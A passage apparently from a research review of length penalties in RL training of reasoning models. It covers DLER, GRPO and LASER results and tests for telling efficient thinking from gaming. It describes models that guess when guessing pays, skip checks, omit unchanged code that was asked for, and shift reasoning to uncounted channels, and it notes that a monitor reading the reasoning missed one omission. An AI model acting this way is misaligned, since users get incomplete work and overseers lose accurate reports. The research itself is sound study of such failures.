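The first problem is bias in the scores. Early in training, many attempts get zero only because they run past the token limit, so rewards within a group become noisy. The variance of the scores was 0.40 with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 0.29 with a limit of 16,000. Like GRPO, DLER subtracts the mean reward for the question, but it divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch rather than that of the group. With GRPO's group-level division, accuracy on AIME kept falling. With the batch-wide version, it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about three points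 higher at a similar length.

Another fault is entropy collapse, in which the model's choice of words becomes so predictable that it stops trying other ways to reason. GRPO limits how much an update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token's probability can rise only from 1% to 1.2% before the algorithm stops reinforcing it. The limit affected about 1% of tokens, many of them words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that begin a new line of thought. When DLER raised the limit, entropy recovered after an initial fall.

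The remaining problem is that many questions offer no useful comparison between attempts, because all 16 attempts earn the same reward. At the start of training, all 16 earned zero on nearly half the questions, and later all 16 earned 1 on about 40% of them. DLER discards these questions and draws new ones until the batch is full. Without this step, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the permitted length.

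Liu and colleagues say that the easy questions make the model overfit to short answers. But under their reward, when every attempt at a question earns 1, every attempt gets a score of zero, so the question can't directly train the model to answer briefly. Discarding such questions probably helps because questions that do provide a training signal take their place in the batch.

These three changes and the cut-off make up the DLER recipe. It reduced the seven-billion-parameter model's average response over five benchmarks from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and accuracy rose on all five. The table compares DLER's results with those of the other designs. The AIME figures are from 2025 for ACOER and from 2024 for the others.

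| Design | Starting model | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the best-answered 20% of questions | Qwen3-8B | 93.4% → 96.0% | 5,577 → 2,990 | 74.1% → 74.4% | 15,326 → 8,714 |
| ACOER | Qwen3-1.7B | 88.8% → 88.4% | 5,553 → 2,134 | 30.0% → 36.7% | 13,298 → 8,922 |
| Bonus of α ÷ √ℓ, α = 4 | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 92.4% → 91.3% | 4,141 → 1,906 | 54.7% → 55.7% | 12,816 → 9,056 |
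| DLER | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 93.6% → 94.2% | 3,999 → 1,634 | 55.4% → 55.6% | 13,241 → 3,230 |

DLER's saving on AIME is by far the largest, but DLER also used far more training than Arora and Zanette did. It ran for 450 steps with 512 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, or about 3.7 million attempts, while Arora and Zanette's 100 steps used 25,600. The starting model had learned by imitating a larger model, so some of DLER's gain in accuracy may come from reinforcement learning itself, and that gain could hide a loss caused by the cut-off.

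Accuracy on AIME fell from 66.4% to 63.5% with a stronger starting model, Nemotron-Nano-8B, and a limit of 6,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to public training data that was too weak for the model. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled down, to the original model. The resulting model still used 46% fewer tokens than the original.

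A cut-off does not penalize tokens below the limit, so a 3,900-token answer to a trivial sum gets the full reward. A difficulty-aware version lowers the limit to 2,000 tokens on questions the model usually gets right. It reduced the average response further, to 2,167 tokens, but accuracy on AIME fell by 1.7 points. A cut-off also encourages guessing near the limit, because an unfinished answer gets no reward.

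### Whether the two accounts conflict

Liu and colleagues also trained with three more elaborate penalties using the same recipe. None improved on the cut-off in both accuracy and length, and each balanced the two differently. *SLAT* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on another model. A cut-off gave 46.2% accuracy at 923 tokens, while two graded penalties gave 45.7% at 617 tokens and 43.9% at 515.

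These results are evidence against the need for a clever penalty. They don't show that every penalty works, because DLER's reward, like a correct-only penalty, gives wrong answers zero whatever their length. Lee and colleagues recommend this, and they also argue that cut-offs are immune to the feedback they blame for collapse. But accuracy on AIME still fell under GRPO, so a cut-off doesn't protect a model from losing accuracy in other ways.

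DLER's changes to optimization also stop GRPO from giving a small length penalty a large effect, a fault that defeats many reward designs. Suppose two correct attempts differ by 1,000 tokens and the penalty is 0.00001 per token. Their rewards differ by only 0.01, but GRPO still scores them +1 and −1. DLER divides by the standard deviation over the whole batch, so if that is 0.4, the scores are about +0.0125 and −0.0125. Because a small penalty now has a small effect, adjusting its weight, as ACOER does, can work as intended.

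Several of the same researchers have since recommended both measures. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) standardize each reward separately and then apply the weights, which keeps a small length weight small even when every attempt is correct. They also found that models tend to pursue whichever reward is easier to earn, almost regardless of the weights. To prevent this, they give the easier reward only when an attempt has earned the harder one, as a correct-only length bonus does.

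Many experiments unintentionally mix the effects of a length reward and a token limit. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) points out that researchers often train models built for 16,000 to 24,000 tokens with a limit of about 4,000. This limit cuts off longer responses, so it is unclear how much of the shortening comes from the length reward. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* used a limit of 2,000 tokens.

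### Choosing a length

Nohara and colleagues studied how much shortening is desirable. They trained three small models at many penalty strengths, using Arora and Zanette's reward, ALP, and a method that gives more weight to short correct answers. They kept the rest of the training the same within each comparison.

In many of these comparisons, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with ALP scored 24.7% using about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% using over 12,000. The pattern also appeared in programming tasks. It was weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, whose unpenalized version matched or slightly beat the best penalized ones.

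Nohara and colleagues then sampled many answers to each question and checked whether the most frequent answer was right. This measure kept improving with length, even where the accuracy of individual answers had levelled off or fallen. For example, suppose a model with short reasoning gives the right answer 45% of the time and the same wrong answer 55% of the time. With longer reasoning, it is right only 40% of the time, but its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, so the most frequent answer is now correct.

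The best target therefore depends on how people will use the model. If they take one answer, a moderate penalty may improve accuracy as well as save tokens. If they take a vote over many answers, the same penalty may remove reasoning that would have made the vote more accurate. But each answer in a vote uses tokens, so a fair test would compare votes that use the same total number. For example, 16 answers of 12,000 tokens use about as many as 29 answers of 6,600.

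Nohara and colleagues found that the best penalty strength varied between models and methods, so designers can't copy a target from another experiment. Designers need to train at several strengths and measure the accuracy of both individual answers and the most frequent answer. In the models that gave the shortest responses, the most frequent answer was also wrong more often, which suggests that those models had lost reasoning they needed.

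### What all these designs leave uncounted

All of these designs measure computation in written tokens. ACOER's reward counts only the reasoning section, so a model could earn the bonus by moving its reasoning into the answer. Total output still fell by 62%, so this shift can't explain most of the reduction. The other designs count the whole response, but none penalizes computation in the hidden state or would penalize the time a tool takes to run.

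Timing the model would cover some of these gaps. Liu and colleagues found that DLER cut the average time per response on AIME from 93 seconds to 24, roughly in line with the fall in tokens. Timing would also capture slow tool calls, but not extra work within a transformer's existing passes, which take the same time whatever they compute.

Accuracy checks don't prevent a model from moving its reasoning to an uncounted channel, and they could make the problem worse. The model stays accurate while its measured computation falls. ACOER's controller can't distinguish this from efficient thinking, so it raises the penalty, which strengthens the incentive to move the rest of the reasoning.

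## Skipping parts of a task while still being graded correct

Penalizing only correct attempts stops a model from gaining by failing quickly, but the model can still learn to skip work that rarely changes its grade. The grader in these experiments only compares the final answer with an answer key, so checking a result, admitting doubt and finishing the dull parts of a job all use tokens but earn reward only when they change the grade.

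### When a guess earns more than thinking

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 plus a brevity bonus of up to 0.3, the size Lee and colleagues used, and a wrong answer earns nothing. On a question with four options, a blind guess uses almost no tokens and earns 0.25 × 1.3 = 0.325 on average. Reasoning that uses the whole token limit gets no bonus. If it is right 30% of the time, it earns 0.30 on average, so the model earns more by guessing even though it will be wrong more often.

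Let g be the chance that a guess is right, p the chance that reasoning is right, and f the fraction of the token limit that the reasoning uses. If the bonus shrinks steadily with length, thinking is worthwhile only when

p × (1.3 − 0.3f) > 1.3 × g

which is the same as

p − g > 0.23 × p × f

In the example, thinking would have to add 6.9 percentage points of accuracy to offset the penalty, but it adds only 5. If the same reasoning took half the limit, it would have to add just 3.5 points, and the model would score higher by thinking (0.345 against 0.325). The model therefore skips thinking on the questions where it adds the least accuracy per token. These are often the hard ones, where reasoning is long and usually fails.

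Average accuracy can hide the fact that a model is guessing on hard questions. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, and the model gets 95% of them right after thinking. The other half are hard, and it gets 30% right after thinking or 25% by guessing. Thinking about every question gives 62.5% accuracy overall, and guessing on the hard half gives 60%. A designer might accept a loss of 2.5 points to use far fewer tokens, without noticing that the model now guesses on half the test.

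Blind guessing is worthwhile only when there are few possible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess earns an average reward of about 0.0013, and reasoning that succeeds 1% of the time earns more. On such questions, the closest equivalent to blind guessing is to stop reasoning early and give a plausible answer.

Subtracting a length term from the reward for a correct answer also favors guessing more than adding one does. Most methods subtract theirs from 1. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* adds its term to 1 and argues that the effect is comparable, because GRPO's scores depend only on differences between rewards. The difference between two correct attempts is the same either way, but subtracting shrinks the difference between a long correct attempt and a wrong one. If the designer subtracts up to 0.3 from 1, the guess earns 0.25 and the full-length reasoning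 0.21. Reasoning then has to be right about 36% of the time to match a guess, compared with 32.5% when the term is added.

Penalizing wrong answers doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to guess instead of reasoning. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward called LASER, which gives 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one, and a bonus of 0.5 for a correct answer within a target length. A guess within that length that is right 25% of the time averages zero. Reasoning that is right 30% of the time averages −0.05 if it runs over the target, so guessing earns more. Within the target, the same reasoning averages 0.10 and earns more than the guess, because LASER doesn't penalize tokens below the target. The incentive to guess is therefore limited to questions that need more tokens than the target allows, and a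 later version of LASER sets longer targets for questions that the model often gets wrong.

Experiments only partly match the prediction that accuracy falls most on hard questions. Liu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with Arora and Zanette's reward at α = 0.2. Its accuracy fell from 83.9% to 78.1% on MATH-500 but only from 28.9% to 28.1% on the harder AIME 2024. They describe this as reward hacking through overly concise answers to simpler questions. They trained with GRPO, and its division by the standard deviation probably contributed. The pattern reversed in a seven-billion-parameter model, which lost 5.0 points on AIME and 3.2 on MATH-500.

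A hard cut-off at 4,096 tokens reduced accuracy more on difficult problems. The smaller model lost 9.7 points on AIME and 6.2 on MATH-500. This fits the calculation better, because a correct answer that runs past the cut-off gets no more reward than a wrong one.

None of this evidence shows a model learning to guess among answer options. On multiple-choice tests of science, law-school reasoning and general knowledge, the models trained with LASER were more accurate than the original model and used fewer tokens. However, they had trained on mathematics problems, where a blind guess is almost never correct, so the experiment didn't test the incentive to guess.

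### What a check is worth

The same arithmetic applies to checking an answer. Suppose a model with a limit of 8,192 tokens writes 2,000 tokens and is right 95% of the time. A check of 500 more tokens lowers the bonus by about 0.018, so it raises the average reward only if it adds at least 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. A check that corrects one answer in 100 therefore lowers the average reward, though someone using the answer to set a drug dose would want it.

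A model has more reason to drop a statement of doubt, because the statement never changes the grade and any penalty on its tokens favors leaving it out. There is little evidence on whether models drop such statements, since the WildBench comparison was too small to settle the question.

The two researchers who trained Qwen3-4B with a length penalty found a likely reason why backtracking (abandoning a line of reasoning and trying again) becomes rarer. They compared the longest and shortest correct attempts at each training question. On average, the longest contained more uses of "wait" per token, so favouring short attempts also favoured less backtracking. Some of the long attempts may have been correct only because the model backtracked and caught a mistake. The length penalty applies equally to those attempts and to ones in which the model rechecked a result that was already right. The only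 thing offsetting this is that attempts with uncaught mistakes earn zero.

*APR* (2026) objects more generally that penalties on the length of a whole response apply equally to redundant and necessary passages, so they risk removing both.

### Lost checking or lost repetition

Arora and Zanette found that backtracking on MATH-500 fell from 19.14 to 6.39 instances per answer as they strengthened their penalty. Checking and exploring alternatives also became rarer. The last two columns show each behaviour as a share of the three combined.

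| Behaviour | Lowest penalty | Highest penalty | Share, lowest | Share, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 4.6 | 1.2 | 9% | 12% |
| Backtracking | 19.14 | 6.39 | 38% | 66% |
| Exploring alternatives | 26.3 | 2.1 | 53% | 22% |

If an answer shrinks to a third of its length and the model backtracks as often per token as before, the number of backtracks also falls to a third, and here it fell by almost exactly that much. Exploration fell by 92%, so the penalty didn't shrink everything in proportion. Trying a second method after the first seems to have succeeded can waste tokens, but it can also reveal that the first was wrong.

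Liu and colleagues argue that their training mainly removed repetition. They used a language model to classify the reasoning behaviours in AIME answers from different points in training. Backtracking fell from over 30% of these behaviours to just above 10%, while the share of verification stayed stable. They conclude that the model kept its core reasoning behaviours and dropped unnecessary backtracking.

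The share of checks can stay the same while their number falls sharply. If an answer goes from 100 such behaviours, 20 of them checks, to 40 with the same share, only eight checks remain. The accuracy results are better evidence for their view. With one version of LASER, AIME responses shrank from 15,956 tokens to 5,263 while accuracy rose from 28.9% to 31.5%. The model evidently didn't need most of the missing text, although, as with DLER, gains from reinforcement learning itself may hide some harm.

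The two studies also differ on which behaviours disappear first. After training, backtracking made up a smaller share of the behaviours with LASER but a larger share in Arora and Zanette's counts. The studies used different categories, models and problems, so the difference may come more from the measurement than from the penalties.

Whether backtracking is wasteful depends on the task. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025), models first learned from examples with a set number of backtracks and then trained by reinforcement learning. Examples with no backtracking worked best for Arc-1D, a set of pattern puzzles, and examples with one backtrack worked best for Countdown, in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. Sudoku needed many more. In a preliminary test on MATH with a very small model, accuracy was 25.74% with one-backtrack examples and 20.78% with none. A penalty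 that pushes every task toward the same low rate of backtracking could therefore remove necessary search from some tasks as well as waste from others.

A model can also check its work less because it has become better at judging when a check is needed. In *VeriThinker*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model only to judge whether solutions were correct. Its reasoning became shorter even though it was not trained on short solutions, and it became better at recognising when further reflection was unnecessary. In *Reasoning Models Reason Inefficiently*, Khullar and Panda find that backtracking can help a model reach the right answer, but that its reasoning is longer than the problem requires.

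The fall from 19.14 to 6.39 therefore probably reflects the loss of both repetition and useful checks. Much of what was lost must have been repetition, since accuracy held up fairly well under moderate penalties. But losing a check lowers benchmark accuracy only if that check would have changed a grade, so we can't tell from accuracy whether the model would still check when an unusual mistake made it necessary.

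### One misspelling in a long text

The two researchers tested this on a task unlike the training problems. They gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word, "independant", and asked how many spelling errors it contained. The original model recited the text word by word, checked each word, and was right in 94% of attempts. After 100 training steps with a correct-only penalty at α = 0.4, accuracy fell to 84%.

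In about 100 attempts per model, the penalized model failed roughly 16 times and the original failed six times. In half of its failures, the penalized model had considered the text paragraph by paragraph and reported no errors, so this shortcut could account for most of the decline. The difference in failure rates is about 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive for a single text. Training itself may also have contributed, because the penalized model was compared with the original and not with a model trained for the same number of steps without a penalty.

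The model decided to work by paragraph at the start of its reasoning, before checking each word could have taken too long. This suggests that the penalty changed how the model planned the task, not only how soon it stopped. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it went back to checking each word, so the penalty had changed its default method without removing its ability to use the more careful one.

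A grader for this task would have marked those answers wrong, so the shortcut would have received no reward. The model had trained only on mathematics, where skipping steps often increased its reward, and it apparently kept skipping them on a task where doing so produced wrong answers. An omission that doesn't reduce reward during training can therefore cause errors on other tasks.

### Code with the unchanged parts missing

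The second case study used a code refactoring benchmark. Refactoring means reorganising a program without changing what it does. Each task contained the code of a class, which is a group of related functions called methods. The model had to turn one method into a standalone function, update any code that used it and return the complete working result. The researchers compared the original Qwen3-4B, a version trained for 100 steps without a penalty, and their most compressed version, with 50 attempts per task.

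On two of the tasks, the compressed model's accuracy dropped sharply. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying the class, but often stopped just before where the old method had been, leaving out all the methods after that point. None of those methods used the extracted method, so none needed any change.

The researchers then reordered the class so that a later method needed editing, and the model's performance recovered fully. This is good evidence that the compressed model could still write the whole class but tended to stop once no edits remained. It doesn't show that the model would copy unchanged methods that came after the last edit.

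A language model asked to look for signs of the omission in the written reasoning couldn't detect them. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have missed the decision to leave code out, but comparing the submitted code with the original would have revealed the omission immediately.

The researchers think the model did the essential parts of the tasks and dropped only a minor requirement. For the refactoring, that is partly right. The model made the difficult changes, and a programmer who merged them into the existing file would lose nothing. But the instructions asked for the complete code. If an automated tool replaced the old file with the model's version, the missing methods would be lost, and any other code that relied on them would break.

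The argument doesn't work for the spelling count, because reading every word was essential to that task. The model was right about what it could leave out in one case and wrong in the other. Both examples are case studies, and the researchers picked the two refactoring tasks because accuracy had dropped there, so they don't show how often such omissions occur.

The refactoring results also show a drawback of counting every token. The penalty covered the final answer as well as the reasoning, so it penalized copying code that the user asked for, even though copying involves almost no deliberation. Exempting the answer would remove the incentive to leave out code, but it would encourage displacement of reasoning into the answer.

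## Tests that tell efficient thinking from gaming

Efficient thinking, displacement and skipped checks can all lower a model's token count while its accuracy holds steady. To tell them apart, researchers have to interfere with the model, for example by interrupting its reasoning or changing a penalty, and see how its answers change.

Most of the tests need three models: the original, a copy trained with the penalty, and a copy trained for the same number of steps without it. The unpenalized copy shows which changes come from further training alone. Researchers also need enough questions to establish that accuracy did not fall. If two models each answer 500 questions once, get about 80% right, and make errors independently, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a real loss of four points could easily go unnoticed.

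### Comparing runs at the same reasoning length

Shorter reasoning can mean that a model makes more progress per token, or only that it stops sooner. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) distinguished these by comparing runs on the same question after the same amount of reasoning. They used 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 MMLU-Pro questions, most with ten options.

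One test compared Qwen3-14B runs with and without an instruction to be brief, stopping both at the same number of reasoning tokens. A run that had already finished kept its answer. For an unfinished run, the test closed the reasoning section and took the option letter the model rated most probable, which left no room for reasoning in the answer. The pairs were then sorted by which runs had finished. A finished run has an answer, while an unfinished one may be halfway through a calculation, so only pairs in which neither run has finished allow a comparison of the reasoning itself.

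One instruction, which gave the model a token limit and told it to choose a suitable strategy, shortened typical reasoning by 12–17%, but the size of the limit hardly mattered. On GPQA, the median length was about 3,740 tokens with a stated limit of 512 and 3,925 with a limit of 16,384. At the same stopping point, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.5 to +1.3 points on GPQA and from −0.9 to +2.0 points on MMLU-Pro. Only the 2.0-point gain, at 512 tokens, was clearly above zero.

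A plainer instruction, to reason very concisely and reach a usable answer quickly, worked better. On MMLU-Pro it raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. When both runs had the same prompt at the moment of answering, the gain was 3.1 points. Pairs in which neither run had finished contributed 1.7 points, and pairs in which only the concise run had finished contributed 1.5. The instruction therefore improved the unfinished reasoning and also made the model stop sooner. At 2,048 tokens the gain was only 1.0 point, and uncertain. In a separate set of runs with less complete records, the same instruction lowered accuracy by 2.7 points at 16,384 tokens.

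OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to have low, medium and high effort settings. Carlon and colleagues cut off each high-effort run at the length where the low- or medium-effort run on the same question had ended. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than the truncated high-effort ones. A second comparison, at a fixed 512 tokens, suggests that most of this gap comes from the lower-effort runs having finished, rather than from more efficient thinking. The table breaks down low effort's lead over high effort, in percentage points.

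| Model and benchmark | Total lead | Only low effort had finished | Neither had finished | Both had finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA | 10.6 | 11.8 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MMLU-Pro | 4.6 | 6.2 | −0.1 | −1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 19.0 | 15.8 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Pro | 7.7 | 7.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

When neither run in a pair had finished, no difference was clearly distinguishable from zero, and high-effort runs could be more accurate when they finished. Finishing early also made the models overconfident. In 21–36% of the completed lower-effort runs, the model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000, compared with 0.2–12% of the interrupted high-effort runs.

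*ThinkBit* (2026) found the same effect in models compressed to save memory. One compressed version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 39.0% on MATH-500 and another scored 27.8%, but they scored about the same when both had to answer after 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. The first version had scored higher mainly because it finished more of its reasoning.

Carlon and colleagues tested instructions and released settings, but their method would also work for comparing a model before and after training with a penalty. If the penalized copy did better than the original at a length where neither had finished, it would be getting more done per written token, which could come from either concise writing or hidden computation. If it did no better, it would only be stopping sooner, which is still efficient when the missing text was useless. The comparison becomes less representative at longer lengths, because the unfinished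 runs are mostly on hard questions. At 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-14B was still reasoning in 31% of its MMLU-Pro runs, and its accuracy was 50% on those runs, compared with 71% overall.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Researchers can also stop a single run after a quarter, half and three quarters of its reasoning and ask for an answer each time. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) measures how far into the reasoning the answer stops changing. If a penalized model's answer stops changing almost at once but the model keeps writing, the written steps may not be producing the answer.

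Simple repetition gives the same result. When Han and colleagues kept only the first quarter of a model's reasoning, nearly half of its correct answers survived, and some wrong answers became right. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) likewise counts the tokens that models write after their answer has settled. Training that removes repetition leaves less text to spare, so each cut should do more damage than it did to the original model. If the reasoning is shorter but cuts do less damage, hidden computation is a better explanation.

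The position of the cut also affects what the test measures. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), fewer than 4% of correct answers were available after a model's first step, and accuracy rose gradually from there. But models that read a completed chain of reasoning tended to copy the answer stated in it, so a cut just after a draft answer may test only copying. An early cut can also make a model look more dependent on its reasoning than it is. *ThinkLess* (2025; distinct from Fang and colleagues' *Thinkless*) attributes the accuracy lost after early cuts to badly formed output.

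### Removing or replacing the reasoning

If a model trained under a penalty hides computation, its answers without reasoning should improve more than those of a copy trained without the penalty. Switching thinking off isn't enough to test this, because models may still reason in their answers. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that they did so more often as the questions became more open-ended. Training can increase this reasoning even without a penalty. After Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with thinking off, its responses were scored as more like thinking than the original model's in 94% of comparisons. Limiting answers to a few tokens prevents models from reasoning in them.

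A gain under that limit doesn't necessarily mean the model is gaming the penalty, because it may have learned new facts or methods during training. Questions that a model already answers correctly without reasoning can't reveal an improvement, and Qwen3-14B answered 50.4% of Carlon and colleagues' MMLU-Pro questions correctly that way.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, chose tasks that a small model solved less than 20% of the time without reasoning and more than 90% with it. They measure how much a model needs its reasoning by

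necessity = (ln p − ln q) ÷ −(ln p + ln q)

where p is the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning and q is the probability without any. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the score is 0.91. If both are 0.9, it is zero.

They apply the same formula after replacing the reasoning with equally long text about an unrelated problem. If a model computes in its hidden state, it needs the extra forward passes but not the words, so its answer should not change. The answers held up in a model they had trained to write irrelevant reasoning before correct answers. However, the replacement was the kind of text this model had learned to write, which made the test easier than it would be on a model trained with a length penalty.

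Replacement text can also lower accuracy itself. In Carlon and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B scored 52% when given its own unfinished reasoning, 39% when given random tokens and 34% when given reasoning from another question. A fall in accuracy after a replacement therefore overstates how much the original text contributed.

### Forcing more thinking

Researchers make a model think longer by blocking the marker that ends its reasoning and inserting a word such as "Wait". If training taught the model to stop before doing useful work, the extra thinking should raise its accuracy.

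Accuracy can also rise with longer thinking in models trained without a length penalty. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In one case accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average thinking grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. They attribute the early rise to more varied answers, not better reasoning. Since unpenalized models can show this rise too, a gain in the penalized copy suggests gaming only if it is larger than the gain in the unpenalized copy.

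Even then, the model was right to stop if the gain in accuracy was too small to cover the penalty on the extra tokens.

A model may still have gamed the penalty even if forcing it to think longer doesn't improve its accuracy. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), forced continuation lengthened a small model's thinking from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000 while accuracy fell, apparently because the new text overwrote useful partial work. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort on questions that depend on knowledge, with almost no change in accuracy. The result also depends on the cue used to prolong thinking. In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025), a specially trained token produced larger gains on some datasets than any fixed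 word.

Models also often fail to correct early mistakes. Carlon and colleagues took the openings of Qwen3-14B runs that had ended in a wrong answer. Immediate answers from these openings were right in 20–30% of cases, and tens of thousands of further tokens raised this only to 27–38%.

### Changing one price

The most direct test of displacement is to change the penalty on one channel and record the use of all the others, as in the Sokoban no-op experiment. A simple measure is

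substitution = rise in computation elsewhere ÷ fall in the penalized channel

with both in the same unit. A value of zero means that the whole reduction is real, and a value of one means that the model has moved all of it. Above one, the penalty has increased total computation.

Answers can grow longer for reasons other than the penalty, as they did when Zeng and colleagues trained with a grader that probably preferred long answers. Researchers therefore need to train several copies of the agent with penalties of different strengths, including zero. If the penalty is pushing computation into another channel, that shift should increase with the penalty and reverse when the other channel is penalized at the same rate.

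Measuring only the penalized quantity can also mislead researchers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty on words typical of reflection in responses written without a thinking section. Mathematics responses near the end of training contained 0.6 such words on average, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The rate per 1,000 characters fell proportionally less, from 0.75 to 0.21, so the responses were also shorter. A model could instead keep reasoning and avoid the listed words, so researchers need to measure response length as well as count those words.

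### Counting the total cost

A full count of an agent's computation includes what the model reads, its reasoning, its answer, code comments, the text of each tool call, the time the tools take to run, and discarded attempts. An agent that takes six turns instead of three, with 5,000 tokens of history at each turn, reads 15,000 more tokens unless the system stores its earlier computation. Reading, writing and running tools use different amounts of resources, so the total should be in seconds, money or arithmetic operations.

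If measured resource use falls much more than total resource use, the model has probably moved some of its work to where it isn't measured. But slow tools, or a grader that gives long explanations higher scores, can also raise the total. Reporting right and wrong answers separately can show the source of a change that an average would hide. When *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) rewarded Qwen3-4B for brevity, the model's reasoning became shorter at first, then lengthened again, mainly in wrong responses.

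Researchers can also fix the total number of tokens in advance. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) first recorded how many tokens a model used with thinking off, then limited the thinking mode to slightly fewer, so that reasoning and answer together came to roughly the same length. Even with a perfect token count, computation hidden within existing forward passes would look like a saving.

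### Tasks the penalty never covered

A model that has learned to skip checks may lose accuracy only on tasks where checks matter more than they did in training, such as finding a single misspelling. An efficient model should stay accurate on these tasks. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports this pattern for a penalty that adapts to the question, with responses to non-mathematical tasks becoming shorter with minimal loss of accuracy. But ordinary benchmarks may contain few questions that a model can get right only by checking its work, so tasks with planted errors are more informative.

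Counting words that signal a check doesn't show whether a model is thinking efficiently or gaming the penalty, for the same reason as with backtracking. *Leash* (2025) reports that words typical of rethinking declined sharply under a length penalty and then levelled off, and interprets this as a loss of redundant reflection.

Unfamiliar tasks alone can also make models check their work less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models reasoned less when given a long input. After stating a final answer, they ended their reasoning 68% of the time with a long input and 57% without one. A spelling test on a long text should therefore also compare both models on short texts.

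### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly, using 4,000 reasoning tokens and 500 answer tokens. After training with a penalty on its reasoning section, it uses 2,000 reasoning tokens and still scores 80%. The table shows possible test results if a single explanation accounted for the whole change. "Short answer" means a limit of 50 tokens on the answer.

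| Test | Before training | Efficient thinking | Work moved to the answer | Hidden computation | Skipped checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 4,500 | 2,500 | 4,300 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Accuracy, short answer | 80% | 80% | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy, no reasoning and short answer | 40% | 40% | 40% | 58% | 40% |
| Accuracy, cut at 1,000 reasoning tokens, short answer | 60% | 70% | 52% | 72% | 60% |
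| Reasoning tokens after retraining with the answer charged too | — | 2,000 | 3,700 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Accuracy on an unpenalized proofreading task | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 76% |
| Same task with forced extra thinking | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 88% |

The easiest form of gaming to recognise is moving reasoning into the answer. The answer has grown by 1,800 tokens while the reasoning has shrunk by 2,000, a substitution ratio of 0.9. Limiting the answer's length removes work that the model needs, and penalising the answer's length moves most of the work back to the reasoning section.

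The first five rows cannot distinguish skipped checks from a harmless habit of stopping once the answer has settled. In both cases the model does no better than the original at 1,000 tokens. The proofreading task does distinguish them. The recovery under forced thinking suggests that the model can still check its work but no longer does so by default.

Only the row without reasoning clearly distinguishes hidden computation from efficient thinking. If the unpenalized copy also rose from 40% to 58% there, the model probably learned the material, and the penalty needn't have moved any computation into the hidden state. If the unpenalized copy stayed at 40%, decoding intermediate results from the hidden state could support the case for hidden computation. The hint test wouldn't help here because it tests what influenced an answer, not where the model worked it out.
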